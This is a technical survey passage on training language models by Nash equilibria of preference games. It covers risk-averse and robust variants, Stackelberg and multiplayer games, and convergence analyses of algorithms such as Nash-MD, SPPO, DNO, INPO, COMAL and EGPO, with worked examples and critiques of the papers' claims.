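The theorem also applies to faulty judges, because a judge that distorts the true win probabilities acts like a choice of $\Psi$. Shi and colleagues warn that training on a judge whose two win probabilities for a pair of responses don't add up to 1 may lead to responses outside the Smith set.

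### Matching a target distribution

If 51 per cent of people prefer one response and 49 per cent prefer another, the equilibrium policy without a penalty always gives the first. Xiao and colleagues proposed that a policy should instead match these percentages. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their target gives each response a probability $\pi^*(y)$ proportional to $e^{r(y)}$.

Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth $\Psi$ can make this target the unique equilibrium strategy in every case. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing $y_i$ and $y_j$ gives only the ratio of their target probabilities. The theorem therefore assumes that the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function $f$ of this ratio, and that the payoff for two identical responses is a constant $C$. Neither $f$ nor $C$ may depend on the target or on the number of possible responses, $n$.

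The proof uses the fact that the target policy must earn the same average payoff against every response the opponent might give. If this holds for every target, the payoff must be $a + b\,\pi^*_j/\pi^*_i$ for different responses and $a - b(n-1)$ for identical ones. Since $C$ can't depend on $n$, $b$ must be zero. Every pair of responses then has the same payoff, so every policy is an equilibrium.

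The theorem fails if the payoff can depend on $n$, the number of possible responses. Suppose there are two responses, with target probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. The first player earns 1 when both players give the same response, $-3/7$ for the common response against the rare one, and $-7/3$ for the rare one against the common one. A policy that matches the targets then averages zero against either response. For a language model, however, $n$ is enormous and unknown.

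Adding a KL penalty also avoids the theorem, which covers only games without one. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the equilibrium of the game with log-odds payoffs, a uniform reference policy and $\tau = 1$ is exactly the target. A penalty for moving away from a uniform policy is the same, up to a constant, as a bonus for randomness, which can be computed without knowing $n$. The equilibrium policy matches the split but loses the one-half guarantee, because a rival that always gives the majority's favourite beats it.

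### Rare bad results

The win rate averages over the opponent's responses, so it doesn't distinguish a steady policy from an erratic one. Against an opponent that mixes $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ equally, $y_1$ wins 50 per cent of the time overall, but only 10 per cent of the time against one of the three. Response $y_4$ wins 45 per cent of the time against each of them.

Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a *risk measure*, which gives bad results more weight. One example is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction of results, such as the worst quarter. Another is *entropic risk*, which increases the weight exponentially as results get worse.

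Risk measures break the constant sum. Suppose each player's value is its average payoff over the worst half of its comparisons. If every comparison is a certain win for one player, and each player is equally likely to be the winner, both values are 0 and their sum is 0. If the judge is indifferent in every comparison, both values are 0.5 and their sum is 1. Both players would therefore gain from steering towards even comparisons.

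What remains is the symmetry, thanks to *translation invariance*. This means that adding a constant to every result adds the same constant to the risk-adjusted value. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the risk measure and suppose the opponent draws its response $Y'$ from a policy $\mu$. Then

$$\mathcal{R}\big[P(y \succ Y')\big] = \mathcal{R}\big[1 - P(Y' \succ y)\big] = 1 + \mathcal{R}\big[-P(Y' \succ y)\big]$$

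The left side is the value of $y$ to the first player. The last term is its value to the second player facing the same opponent, if the second player's payoff is the negative of the first's. The two values differ by 1 for every response, so both players rank the responses identically and make the same updates, and training can still use a single policy. Horwitz and colleagues also prove that self-play with a suitable update rule converges to a unique equilibrium if the KL penalty is strong enough to outweigh the distortion from the risk measure.

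With this change, the players' final values don't add up to a constant, although the paper describes it as preserving the constant-sum structure. The one-half guarantee is also lost. For example, if each player in the game with four responses maximises the average over its worst quarter of results, without a KL penalty, one equilibrium policy answers $y_4$ 89 per cent of the time and each of the others about 4 per cent of the time. A rival that always answers $y_1$ beats this policy 54 per cent of the time.

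The framework can apply a risk measure to prompts, to the model's sampled responses, to groups such as annotators, or to the opponent's responses. Horwitz and colleagues focus on the opponent's responses. This is an odd choice given their motivating cases, such as a chatbot that coached a teenager towards suicide, where the danger comes from rare users and prompts.

Their experiments nevertheless measure results across prompts. They trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset labelled for both helpfulness and harm, and tested them against eight opponents. A model won a comparison only if an AI judge preferred its answer and a separate model rated that answer safer. The table gives the average win rate, in per cent, on the worst eighth of the prompts in four test sets. All five models used the same training method apart from the risk measure.

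| | Random prompts | Safety conflicts with helpfulness | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk measure | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Entropic risk, parameter 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic risk, parameter 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| Worst quarter (CVaR) | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
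| Worst eighth (CVaR) | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

Entropic risk with a parameter of 10 did best on every set of prompts, and Horwitz and colleagues report no loss in average performance on random prompts. But the other three risk measures did slightly worse than using no risk measure on both sets of harmful prompts. The evaluation used only 100 samples, so the worst eighth is about a dozen prompts, and most of the differences are smaller than the reported spreads. A well-chosen risk measure may help, but the results don't support the paper's description of risk-adjusted methods in general as "Pareto-dominant".

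### An uncertain judge

In the robust game of Ahmed and colleagues, the opponent also picks the preferences from a region around the judge's estimates. The game is zero-sum but not symmetric because only the opponent has this choice, so the policy's guaranteed win rate usually falls below one half.

The minimax theorem doesn't apply either. The opponent chooses both the rival's probabilities and the preference probabilities, and the payoff multiplies the two, so it isn't convex in them jointly. The order of play then matters, and the guarantee holds only for a policy chosen to do well when the opponent moves second.

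To make the problem tractable, Ahmed and colleagues replace the limit on the preferences with a penalty. The opponent can now choose almost any preferences but incurs a penalty for moving away from the judge's estimates, and a further variable on the policy's side adjusts that penalty. The resulting game has four components (the policy, the penalty, the rival and the preferences) and can be solved with gradient steps. Its value never exceeds that of the original problem, apart from a small truncation error, so it gives a cautious estimate.

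The estimate can be too cautious to be useful. For a region of size $\rho$, the convergence theorem allows an error of at least $\rho/(4\tau)$ unless a further assumption holds. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.05$, values from the paper's experiments, this error is 1, as large as the whole range of win rates.

The method worked much better than this bound suggests. Ahmed and colleagues built 60 games with three responses in a cycle, where one majority was slim, at 51.5 to 54 per cent, and the others were at least 75 per cent. They trained policies with a variant of the method that the theorem doesn't cover. With $\rho = 0.2$, the robust policy's worst-case value was within 0.0014 of the best possible, while the ordinary equilibrium policy's was 0.032 below it. But policies trained with $\rho = 0.4$ were too cautious and did worse than the ordinary ones when the preferences moved only slightly.

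A larger test used 8,000 film-review prompts with eight continuations each, and three simulated groups of annotators who liked detailed, concise or balanced text. Ahmed and colleagues weighted the groups equally in training and then varied the weights. For every combination of training and test regions, the robust policy beat the ordinary one under at least 76 per cent of the new weightings. The smallest training region worked best. In the summarisation task, the robust policy won five of six comparisons under outside judges, with win rates of 58 to 73 per cent, and tied the sixth. These judges were not used in training, so the gains carried over to new preferences.

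### Letting the second player see the answer

Players in the preference game answer at the same time. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), one policy, the *leader*, answers first, and another, the *follower*, reads that answer before giving its own. Without KL penalties, the leader's reward is the probability that the judge prefers its answer and the follower's is one minus that probability, so the game is still constant-sum.

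The players no longer have the same task, and a mixed strategy loses its value because the follower sees the response the leader has drawn. Without penalties, the leader can therefore always give the response whose worst result is best:

$$\max_y \min_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

If there is a Condorcet winner, the leader gives it and wins half the time, because the follower can do no better than copy it. With a cycle, the leader's guarantee falls below one half. In the game with four responses, the leader always answers $y_4$, which wins at least 45 per cent of the time. The equal mixture of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ guarantees 50 per cent against a rival that can't see the answer but only 10 per cent against one that can. Choosing $y_4$ makes sense if someone will revise the answer, but in ordinary use it means giving a response that loses to every alternative.

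The follower now has the guarantee of winning at least half the time, because it can always copy the leader. Pásztor and colleagues use the follower to improve drafts when the model is in use. It can also revise its own answers repeatedly. If preferences form a cycle, these revisions take it through every response in the cycle, and a user can stop at the one they like. With both KL penalties, the game has exactly one equilibrium. In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the follower did better than policies from RLHF and from the ordinary game, and the leader did about as well as the policy from the ordinary game. Some of the follower's advantage may come simply from having a draft to work from.

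### More players and more answers

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that training against one opponent at a time can make a policy oscillate. In their game, each of $n$ policies plays against all the others. They define the payoff as the probability that a response is preferred to the whole group of rival responses, but their update rule uses the average of the pairwise win rates.

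With averaged win rates and no KL penalty, the $n$ players' rewards always add up to $n/2$. This constant sum guarantees little by itself, because the minimax theorem covers only two players. The one-half guarantee still holds because, if all the opponents use the same policy, the average win rate against them equals the win rate against one of them. Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that the two-player equilibrium policy is therefore also an equilibrium of this game, and the extra players bring no theoretical advantage. Wu and colleagues report better benchmark results than two-player methods. They also let different judges score different players, but they have no guarantee for that version.

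Cai and Zheng obtain a stronger guarantee by letting the model give $k$ answers, from which the user picks a favourite. They prove that the right policy, sampled $k$ times, wins at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time against any rival that gives one answer. That is 50 per cent for one answer, 75 per cent for three and 90 per cent for nine. If the rival's answer is also among the $k$, the model is counted as the winner.

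The policy comes from a game in which $k+1$ players each give one answer, and a player's reward is the probability that the user likes its answer best. In one equilibrium, all the players use the same policy, so by symmetry each wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time, and no player can do better by switching. A rival facing $k$ samples from this policy is like a player who has switched, so it also wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time, and the samples win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time.

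No method can guarantee a rate higher than $k/(k+1)$ in general. If users rank a very large number of responses completely at random, each of any $k+1$ different responses is equally likely to be a given user's favourite among them, so the favourite is one of a given $k$ of them with probability $k/(k+1)$.

Sampling the ordinary equilibrium policy several times may not help at all. Suppose 51 per cent of users want a short answer and 49 per cent want a long one. The ordinary policy always gives the short answer, so a rival that gives the long answer wins 49 per cent of the time no matter how many samples the model gives. The policy for three answers gives the short one about half the time, and its three samples win 94 per cent of the time against either rival. Its guarantee for a single answer is weaker, though. In general, a policy that meets the guarantee for three answers is only guaranteed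 to win a quarter of the time when it gives one.

With more than two players, there is no general proof that self-play reaches the equilibrium. Cai and Zheng avoid this problem with a two-player game in which one side draws $k$ answers from its policy and the other draws $\ell$. The game is constant-sum but not symmetric when $k \neq \ell$. If both sides use the same policy and ties are broken at random, the side with $k$ answers wins $k/(k+\ell)$ of the time, whatever that policy is, because each of the $k+\ell$ answers is equally likely to be the user's favourite. Because this score is constant, the two players' gradients are opposites, so they make identical updates and one policy is enough. The side with $k$ answers can guarantee a win rate of $k/(k+\ell)$, which is 75 per cent for nine answers against three.

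Cai and Zheng haven't yet tested the method on language models. The guarantee also assumes that users, or a model acting for them, reliably pick the best answer from the list, and this gets harder as the list grows.

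## How can the equilibrium be computed with language models?

For a small table of win probabilities, a linear program finds the equilibrium exactly. A language model can produce far too many responses for that, so developers approach the equilibrium by repeatedly sampling responses, having the judge compare them, and adjusting the policy. Self-play, the obvious method, trains the policy against itself, but the policy can beat its previous version at every step and still move away from the equilibrium.

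### Why self-play can circle

Most of the methods build on the *multiplicative-weights update*. For a single prompt, it is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

Each update shifts probability toward responses that win more often against the current policy, and $\eta$ sets the step size.

Suppose $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, $y_2$ always beats $y_3$, and $y_3$ always beats $y_1$. The equilibrium gives each response probability one third. If the policy starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three responses win 55, 35 and 60 per cent of the time against it, and one step with $\eta = 1$ gives about (0.523, 0.257, 0.220). The new policy beats the old one 51 per cent of the time, but its distance from the equilibrium, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, rises from 0.070 to 0.075. A second step raises it to 0.080. While $y_1$ is common, $y_3$ wins often and its probability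 rises. That helps $y_2$, which then helps $y_1$, so the policy circles the equilibrium while moving further from it.

A smaller step slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. If $Z_t$ is the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) = \log Z_t - \eta\, P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t)$$

If the equilibrium gives every response positive probability, each response scores exactly one half against it, so $P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t) = \tfrac12$ for any policy $\pi_t$. The current policy also scores one half against itself, so the win rates in $Z_t$ have mean one half. Because $Z_t$ averages an exponential of these win rates, $\log Z_t$ is at least $\eta/2$. Every step therefore increases the distance to the equilibrium, unless all responses win equally often.

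Cycles cause this problem. A Condorcet winner scores above one half against every other policy, and with small enough steps this advantage outweighs the drift and moves the policy toward the winner.

### Why the average converges

The average of all the policies so far does approach the equilibrium, even while the current policy circles. Adding up the updates for one response $y$ gives

$$\log \pi_{T+1}(y) = \log \pi_1(y) + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \succ \pi_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log Z_t$$

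The left-hand side can't be above zero, because it is the logarithm of a probability. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) limits each $\log Z_t$ to at most $\eta/2 + \eta^2/8$. The average of the win rates $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the win rate of $y$ against the average policy $\bar\pi_T$, so

$$P(y \succ \bar\pi_T) \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{\log(1/\pi_1(y))}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}$$

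From the example's starting point, with the best choice of $\eta$, no rival can beat the average policy more than 59 per cent of the time after 100 steps, or 50.9 per cent after 10,000. In general, the duality gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves the same rate for its method.

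The average policy is awkward to use with language models because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their probabilities. To sample from the true average, a developer has to keep every past policy and pick one at random for each answer. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred versions need about 1.6 terabytes. In *COMAL*, Liu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has implemented this approach for language models. Munos and colleagues tried a moving average of past parameters as an approximation that needs less storage, but most later work aims for last-iterate convergence, so that developers can keep only the final model.

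### Nash-MD

The algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, aims at the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. MD stands for mirror descent, the family of methods to which multiplicative weights belongs. Each step begins by mixing the current policy with the reference policy $\mu$:

$$\pi_t^{\mu}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$$

This is a *geometric* mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. The policy then takes a multiplicative-weights step from the mixture, using win rates against the mixture:

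$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\mu}(y)\, e^{\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t^{\mu})}$$

In the example, let the reference policy be uniform and $\tau = 0.5$, with $\eta = 1$ as before. The mixture is about (0.415, 0.322, 0.263), at a distance of 0.018 from the equilibrium. The responses win 53, 42 and 55 per cent of the time against the mixture, and the update gives about (0.427, 0.298, 0.275), at a distance of 0.019. All of the improvement comes from the move towards the reference policy, and the win-rate step still slightly increases the distance from the equilibrium. The example favours the method because the reference policy here is also the equilibrium.

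Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game starts from the same mixture but uses win rates against the current policy $\pi_t$. It reaches a distance of 0.022 in the example. Liu and colleagues prove that its last iterate also converges, so convergence doesn't require playing against the mixture.

Munos and colleagues prove that each step of Nash-MD satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau^* \| \pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1 - \eta_t \tau)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau^* \| \pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2$$

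where $\pi_\tau^*$ is the penalised equilibrium. The penalty shrinks the distance by a fixed share, while the step itself adds an error of order $\eta_t^2$. If the step size falls as $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, the errors fade quickly enough to give

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau^* \| \pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)}$$

This $O(1/T)$ bound is weak when the penalty is small. Because win rates differ by at most 1, the equilibrium condition implies that the penalised equilibrium is within $1/\tau$ of the reference policy. Munos and colleagues chose $\tau = 0.008$ for their experiments, which makes this limit 125. The bound doesn't fall below 125 until about the thousandth step. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes 12.5 million steps, each an exact update of the whole policy.

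With a fixed step size, Nash-MD can settle in the wrong place. If the policy stops changing, the update rule implies that

$$\log \pi(y) = \log \mu(y) + \frac{P(y \succ \pi^{\mu})}{\tau} + c$$

The true equilibrium condition has $\pi$ in place of $\pi^{\mu}$ on the right-hand side. The policy has therefore learned the best response to an opponent slightly weaker than itself, and this error disappears only as $\eta$ goes to zero.

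A neural network needs further approximations. The geometric mixture requires a sum over all possible texts, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which gives a different distribution over whole responses. They also replace the exact update with policy-gradient steps. For a sampled response $y$ and an opponent's response $y'$, the gradient is

$$\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \Big( P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \Big)$$

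The weight of the reference policy in the mixture becomes a free parameter. At 0 the method is plain self-play, and at 1 the opponent is the fixed reference policy. Weights between 0.125 and 0.375 worked best in the summarisation experiment.

### Turning the update into a loss

Policy gradients need fresh samples at every step. An alternative is to collect a batch of comparisons, fit the next policy to them as in supervised learning, and repeat. The multiplicative-weights update gives the target:

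$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t$$

The left side is easy to compute from two models. The right side contains a win rate against all the policy's possible responses and a sum over all possible texts. The methods differ in how they handle these two terms.

**SPPO.** The method of Wu and colleagues, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), estimates the win rate and replaces the sum with a constant. For each prompt, the current policy writes $K$ responses and the judge compares each with all the others, which takes on the order of $K^2$ comparisons. The next policy minimises

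$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\Big[ \Big( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta \big( \hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12 \big) \Big)^2 \Big]$$

A response becomes more probable if it wins more than half the time and less probable if it wins less than half, and a tie leaves its probability unchanged.

The loss replaces $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$. This approximation is good for small steps because, by the inequality used above, $\log Z_t$ always lies between $\eta/2$ and $\eta/2 + \eta^2/8$. In the example with $\eta = 1$, the target probabilities add up to 1.005 instead of 1. With $\eta = 10$ they would add up to 1.43, and no policy could match them. The inequality is a better reason for the approximation than the one Wu and colleagues give, which supposes that each comparison is a certain win or a certain loss with equal chance. Under that assumption, every response's win rate against a large sample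 tends to one half, and there is nothing to learn.

**DNO.** Direct Nash optimisation (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, gets rid of $\log Z_t$ by comparing two responses. Subtracting the equation for $y'$ from the equation for $y$ cancels it, so the exact update satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\eta} \Big[ \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y')}{\pi_t(y')} \Big] = P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)$$

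DNO passes both sides through the logistic function and trains the left to match the right with a cross-entropy loss. The loss is *contrastive*, meaning it depends only on the difference between two responses.

This resembles direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the best RLHF policy so that $\tau \log(\pi(y)/\mu(y))$ replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. The developer can then train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. DPO treats the preferred response as a certain winner, whereas DNO's target is a probability that depends on two win rates. In the example, the target for $y_3$ and $y_2$ is $\sigma(0.60 - 0.35) \approx 0.56$.

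The practical version of DNO drops most of this difference. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented it and list its departures from the theory in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. A stronger model rates each response from 0 to 6, the trainer keeps only pairs with a wide gap in ratings, and the policy then trains on them with the ordinary DPO loss. Keeping only wide gaps can bring the target close to 1 only if the trainer also rescales the loss, because win rates differ by at most 1 and the target otherwise can't exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Even with rescaling, a wide gap in ratings needn't mean a wide gap in win rates.

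Ratings also undermine the reason for using a game, because they give each response to a prompt a single number, and pairs built from these ratings can't form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how the method handles cyclic preferences. The method's convergence guarantee applies to the average of the exact policies, but their experiments use individual checkpoints.

In exchange, rating takes few calls, because one call to the rating model covers all the responses to a prompt. For about 64,000 prompts, three rounds took roughly 126,000 calls, including one per prompt for the stronger model's own answer. The three rounds took 35 to 45 hours with four A100 GPUs.

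**INPO.** Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win rates altogether. Their method, INPO, follows ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game. For two responses, they define

$$h_t(\pi; y, y') = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \eta\tau \log \frac{\mu(y)}{\mu(y')} - (1 - \eta\tau) \log \frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}$$

For the exact next policy, this equals $\eta\,[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)]$. Instead of estimating that target, INPO draws two responses from the current policy, asks the judge once which is better, and minimises

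$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \big( h_t(\pi; y_w, y_l) - \tfrac{\eta}{2} \big)^2 \Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Every pair has the same target, however close the contest.

This works because $y'$ is a random draw from $\pi_t$, so a single verdict on $y$ against $y'$ is an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the win rate of $y$ against $\pi_t$. Writing $h_t$ as $g(y) - g(y')$ and expanding the square shows that, with either target, the policy affects the expected loss only through the average of $h_t^2$ and $-4\eta$ times the covariance between $g(y)$ and $P(y \succ \pi_t)$. The two losses therefore differ by a constant, so the same policy minimises both. The proof fails if the responses come from an older model or from someone else's dataset.

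Zhang and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence to the penalised equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$, assuming that $|\log(\pi_t(y)/\mu(y))|$ stays below a fixed bound throughout training. They ran three iterations, after which the theorem's bound, for any plausible $\tau$, is still larger than the $1/\tau$ limit that holds before training starts. The theorem therefore can't explain the good benchmark results they report.

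### Moving the reference policy

A smaller $\tau$ weakens the one-half guarantee less but slows convergence. With the largest step size that Liu and colleagues' theorem allows, mirror descent needs about 230 steps to cut the upper bound on its distance from equilibrium by a factor of ten when $\tau = 0.1$, and about 36,000 when $\tau = 0.008$.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO), and Liu and colleagues keep $\tau$ fixed and move the reference policy instead. They solve the penalised game, make its equilibrium the new reference policy, and solve the game again. If $\pi_\tau$ is the penalised equilibrium for the reference policy $\mu$, and $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium of the original game, the equilibrium condition gives

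$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_\tau) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau \| \mu) - \frac{1}{\tau} \Big[ P(\pi^* \succ \pi_\tau) - \tfrac12 \Big]$$

The last bracket is never negative, because $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every policy. Each round therefore brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$, unless $\pi_\tau$ equals $\mu$. In that case every response wins half the time against $\mu$, so $\mu$ is already an equilibrium.

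Progress can be slow. In the earlier example, A is the Condorcet winner, but if training starts from a uniform reference policy with $\tau = 0.5$, B is ahead after the first round. Even if each round solves its game exactly, A doesn't overtake B until the sixth round, and its probability takes about 50 rounds to pass 99 per cent. Wang and colleagues trained for three or four rounds.

Their practical algorithm also differs from the one in the proof. It keeps the opponent and the reference policy fixed for a set number of training steps, then replaces both. If each round were trained to convergence, it would produce $\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\tau}$, which is the multiplicative-weights update with step size $1/\tau$. This update circles when preferences form a cycle. In an ablation, updating the reference policy worked clearly better than keeping it fixed, but this doesn't show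 that the policy was nearing the equilibrium.

COMAL is closer to its theory because its inner loop, which uses INPO as the solver, plays against the current policy. Its convergence theorem assumes that some equilibrium uses every response the initial model can produce. Without ties, this rules out any game with a Condorcet winner or a response outside the Smith set. A language model gives some probability to nonsense, so the assumption almost certainly fails in practice. The step-by-step improvement above only requires the initial model to cover the responses that the equilibrium uses.

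### Looking one step ahead

Self-play circles because each update responds to an opponent that is about to change. An *extragradient* method first takes a trial step and measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates to take the real step. In the three-way cycle without a penalty, the trial step leads to (0.523, 0.257, 0.220), the same policy as before. The responses win 52, 35 and 63 per cent of the time against it. Applying these win rates at the starting point gives (0.512, 0.259, 0.229), which is 0.066 from the equilibrium. The starting point was 0.070 away, so this step moves closer to the equilibrium, while plain self-play moved further from it.

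Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) apply this to the penalised game in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. They prove that the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step (*linear* convergence). With a uniform reference policy and a suitably small penalty, the same algorithm reaches a duality gap of $\delta$ in the original game in a number of steps proportional to $1/\delta$, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike the other guarantees, theirs allows for noisy win rates. The noise adds a fixed error but doesn't slow convergence.

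The theorem holds only if the step size is below roughly $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses, so even for these the step size would have to be smaller than about one five-billionth. Developers use far larger steps, which the theorem doesn't cover.

SPPO, DNO and INPO have to solve a whole minimisation problem in each round, and in practice they stop early. Zhou and colleagues also address this weakness, by expressing each half-step of EGPO as one gradient step on a squared loss over pairs of responses. The two steps are exactly equivalent if the policy has a separate parameter for each response and the pairs are drawn uniformly from all responses. Most uniformly drawn texts would be gibberish, so they sample from the current model at a high temperature instead. This way of training may matter more than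 the extra half-step. Nash-MD trained with the squared loss beat the policy-gradient version about 70 per cent of the time, while EGPO beat the squared-loss version only about 55 per cent of the time.

An *optimistic* update looks ahead without a second round of comparisons. It assumes that win rates will keep changing as they did in the last step:

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = \log \pi_t(y) + \eta \big[ 2 P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1}) \big] + c$$

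The second step in the example then reduces the distance from 0.075 to 0.072, where plain self-play increased it to 0.080.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* proves that this method, optimistic multiplicative weights, converges to an equilibrium of the original game without any penalty. The policy may oscillate during an initial *burn-in* period, but after that its distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If there are several equilibria, the policy approaches the one closest to its starting point. An earlier proof required a unique equilibrium, and its bound on the burn-in time grew exponentially as the equilibrium's smallest probability shrank, while the new bound grows polynomially.

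Like COMAL, the theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The speed also depends on the cube of the equilibrium's smallest probability. If an equilibrium spreads over 1,000 responses, this factor is at most one billionth. The paper cites a result that optimistic multiplicative weights can be arbitrarily slow even in games with two actions per player, so it cannot have a fast rate for every game.

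The table compares the guarantees. They all apply to policies with a separate parameter for each response, and none covers training a neural network's weights.

| Method | What converges | Proved speed | Main assumptions | Cost in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average policy, to the original equilibrium | Gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Exact solution of each regression | About $K^2$ comparisons per prompt |
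| DNO | Average policy, to the original equilibrium | Same exact update as SPPO | Exact win rates | One rating call per prompt, plus a stronger model's answers |
| Nash-MD | Current policy, to the penalised equilibrium | Distance shrinks as $1/T$ | Exact updates | Sampling from a mixture of two models |
| INPO | Current policy, to the penalised equilibrium | Distance shrinks as $1/T$ | Bounded log-ratios throughout training | One verdict per pair |
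| MPO | Current policy, to the original equilibrium | No rate in the original paper | Near-exact solution of each penalised game | Many rounds of training |
| COMAL | Current policy, to the original equilibrium | No overall rate; linear within each round | An equilibrium that uses every response | Many rounds of training |
| EGPO | Current policy, to either equilibrium | Linear with a penalty; about $1/\delta$ steps without | Step size below about $1/(2n)$ | Two sets of comparisons per step |
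| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Current policy, to the original equilibrium | Linear after burn-in | An equilibrium that uses every response | One set of comparisons per step |

### Finding the equilibrium when the model answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* draws $N$ responses from the base model, has a preference model compare every pair, and computes the equilibrium of the resulting table. The user receives one response drawn from that equilibrium. This works even for models available only through an API.

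The paper gives two ways to compute the equilibrium. Best-of-Nash solves a linear program in time that grows roughly as $N^{3.5}$, where $N$ is the number of responses. Nash Mirror Descent starts with equal probabilities and makes a series of optimistic updates, each taking about $N^2$ operations. It then returns the average of the policies from these updates, which is easy to compute because each policy is a list of $N$ numbers.

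The guarantee depends on the preference model's error $\varepsilon$ and a coverage number $C$. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the model's estimates and the true probabilities on pairs of base-model responses, and $C$ is 1 divided by the probability of the base model's least likely response. With at least $4C\log(2/\varepsilon)$ samples, the duality gap of Best-of-Nash under the true preferences is at most $3\varepsilon C$. Suppose the base model has ten equally likely responses and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. The guarantee then requires 185 samples, and the bound on the gap is 0.6, so the strongest rival could still win 80 per cent of the time. The bound for Nash Mirror Descent is $5\varepsilon C$, which is 1 here and so guarantees nothing.

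Better algorithms can't improve this upper bound by more than a constant factor. The paper constructs cases in which every inference-time method has a gap of at least $\varepsilon C/(2\sqrt{2})$, or 0.07 with the same numbers. This happens because a preference model with a small average error can still be badly wrong about one rare response, which can't be identified from samples of the base model. Real texts have such tiny probabilities that $C$ becomes very large and the upper bound is useless.

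The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. On 100 summarisation prompts with 64 samples each, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against reference answers from 63 to 74 per cent, about the same as a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO. With 64 samples, the method needs 2,016 comparisons for every prompt, and it must make them each time someone uses the model, whereas a developer only has to train a model once. The method also can't produce a good answer that the base model almost never gives.

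## Do preference games train better models than reward models do?

In theory, the preference game has an advantage only when people's comparisons don't fit a single score for each response. Studies of human votes and AI judges' verdicts have found such misfits, but they are often small. Few experiments that train models with both approaches isolate the effect of the game.

### How often AI judges contradict themselves

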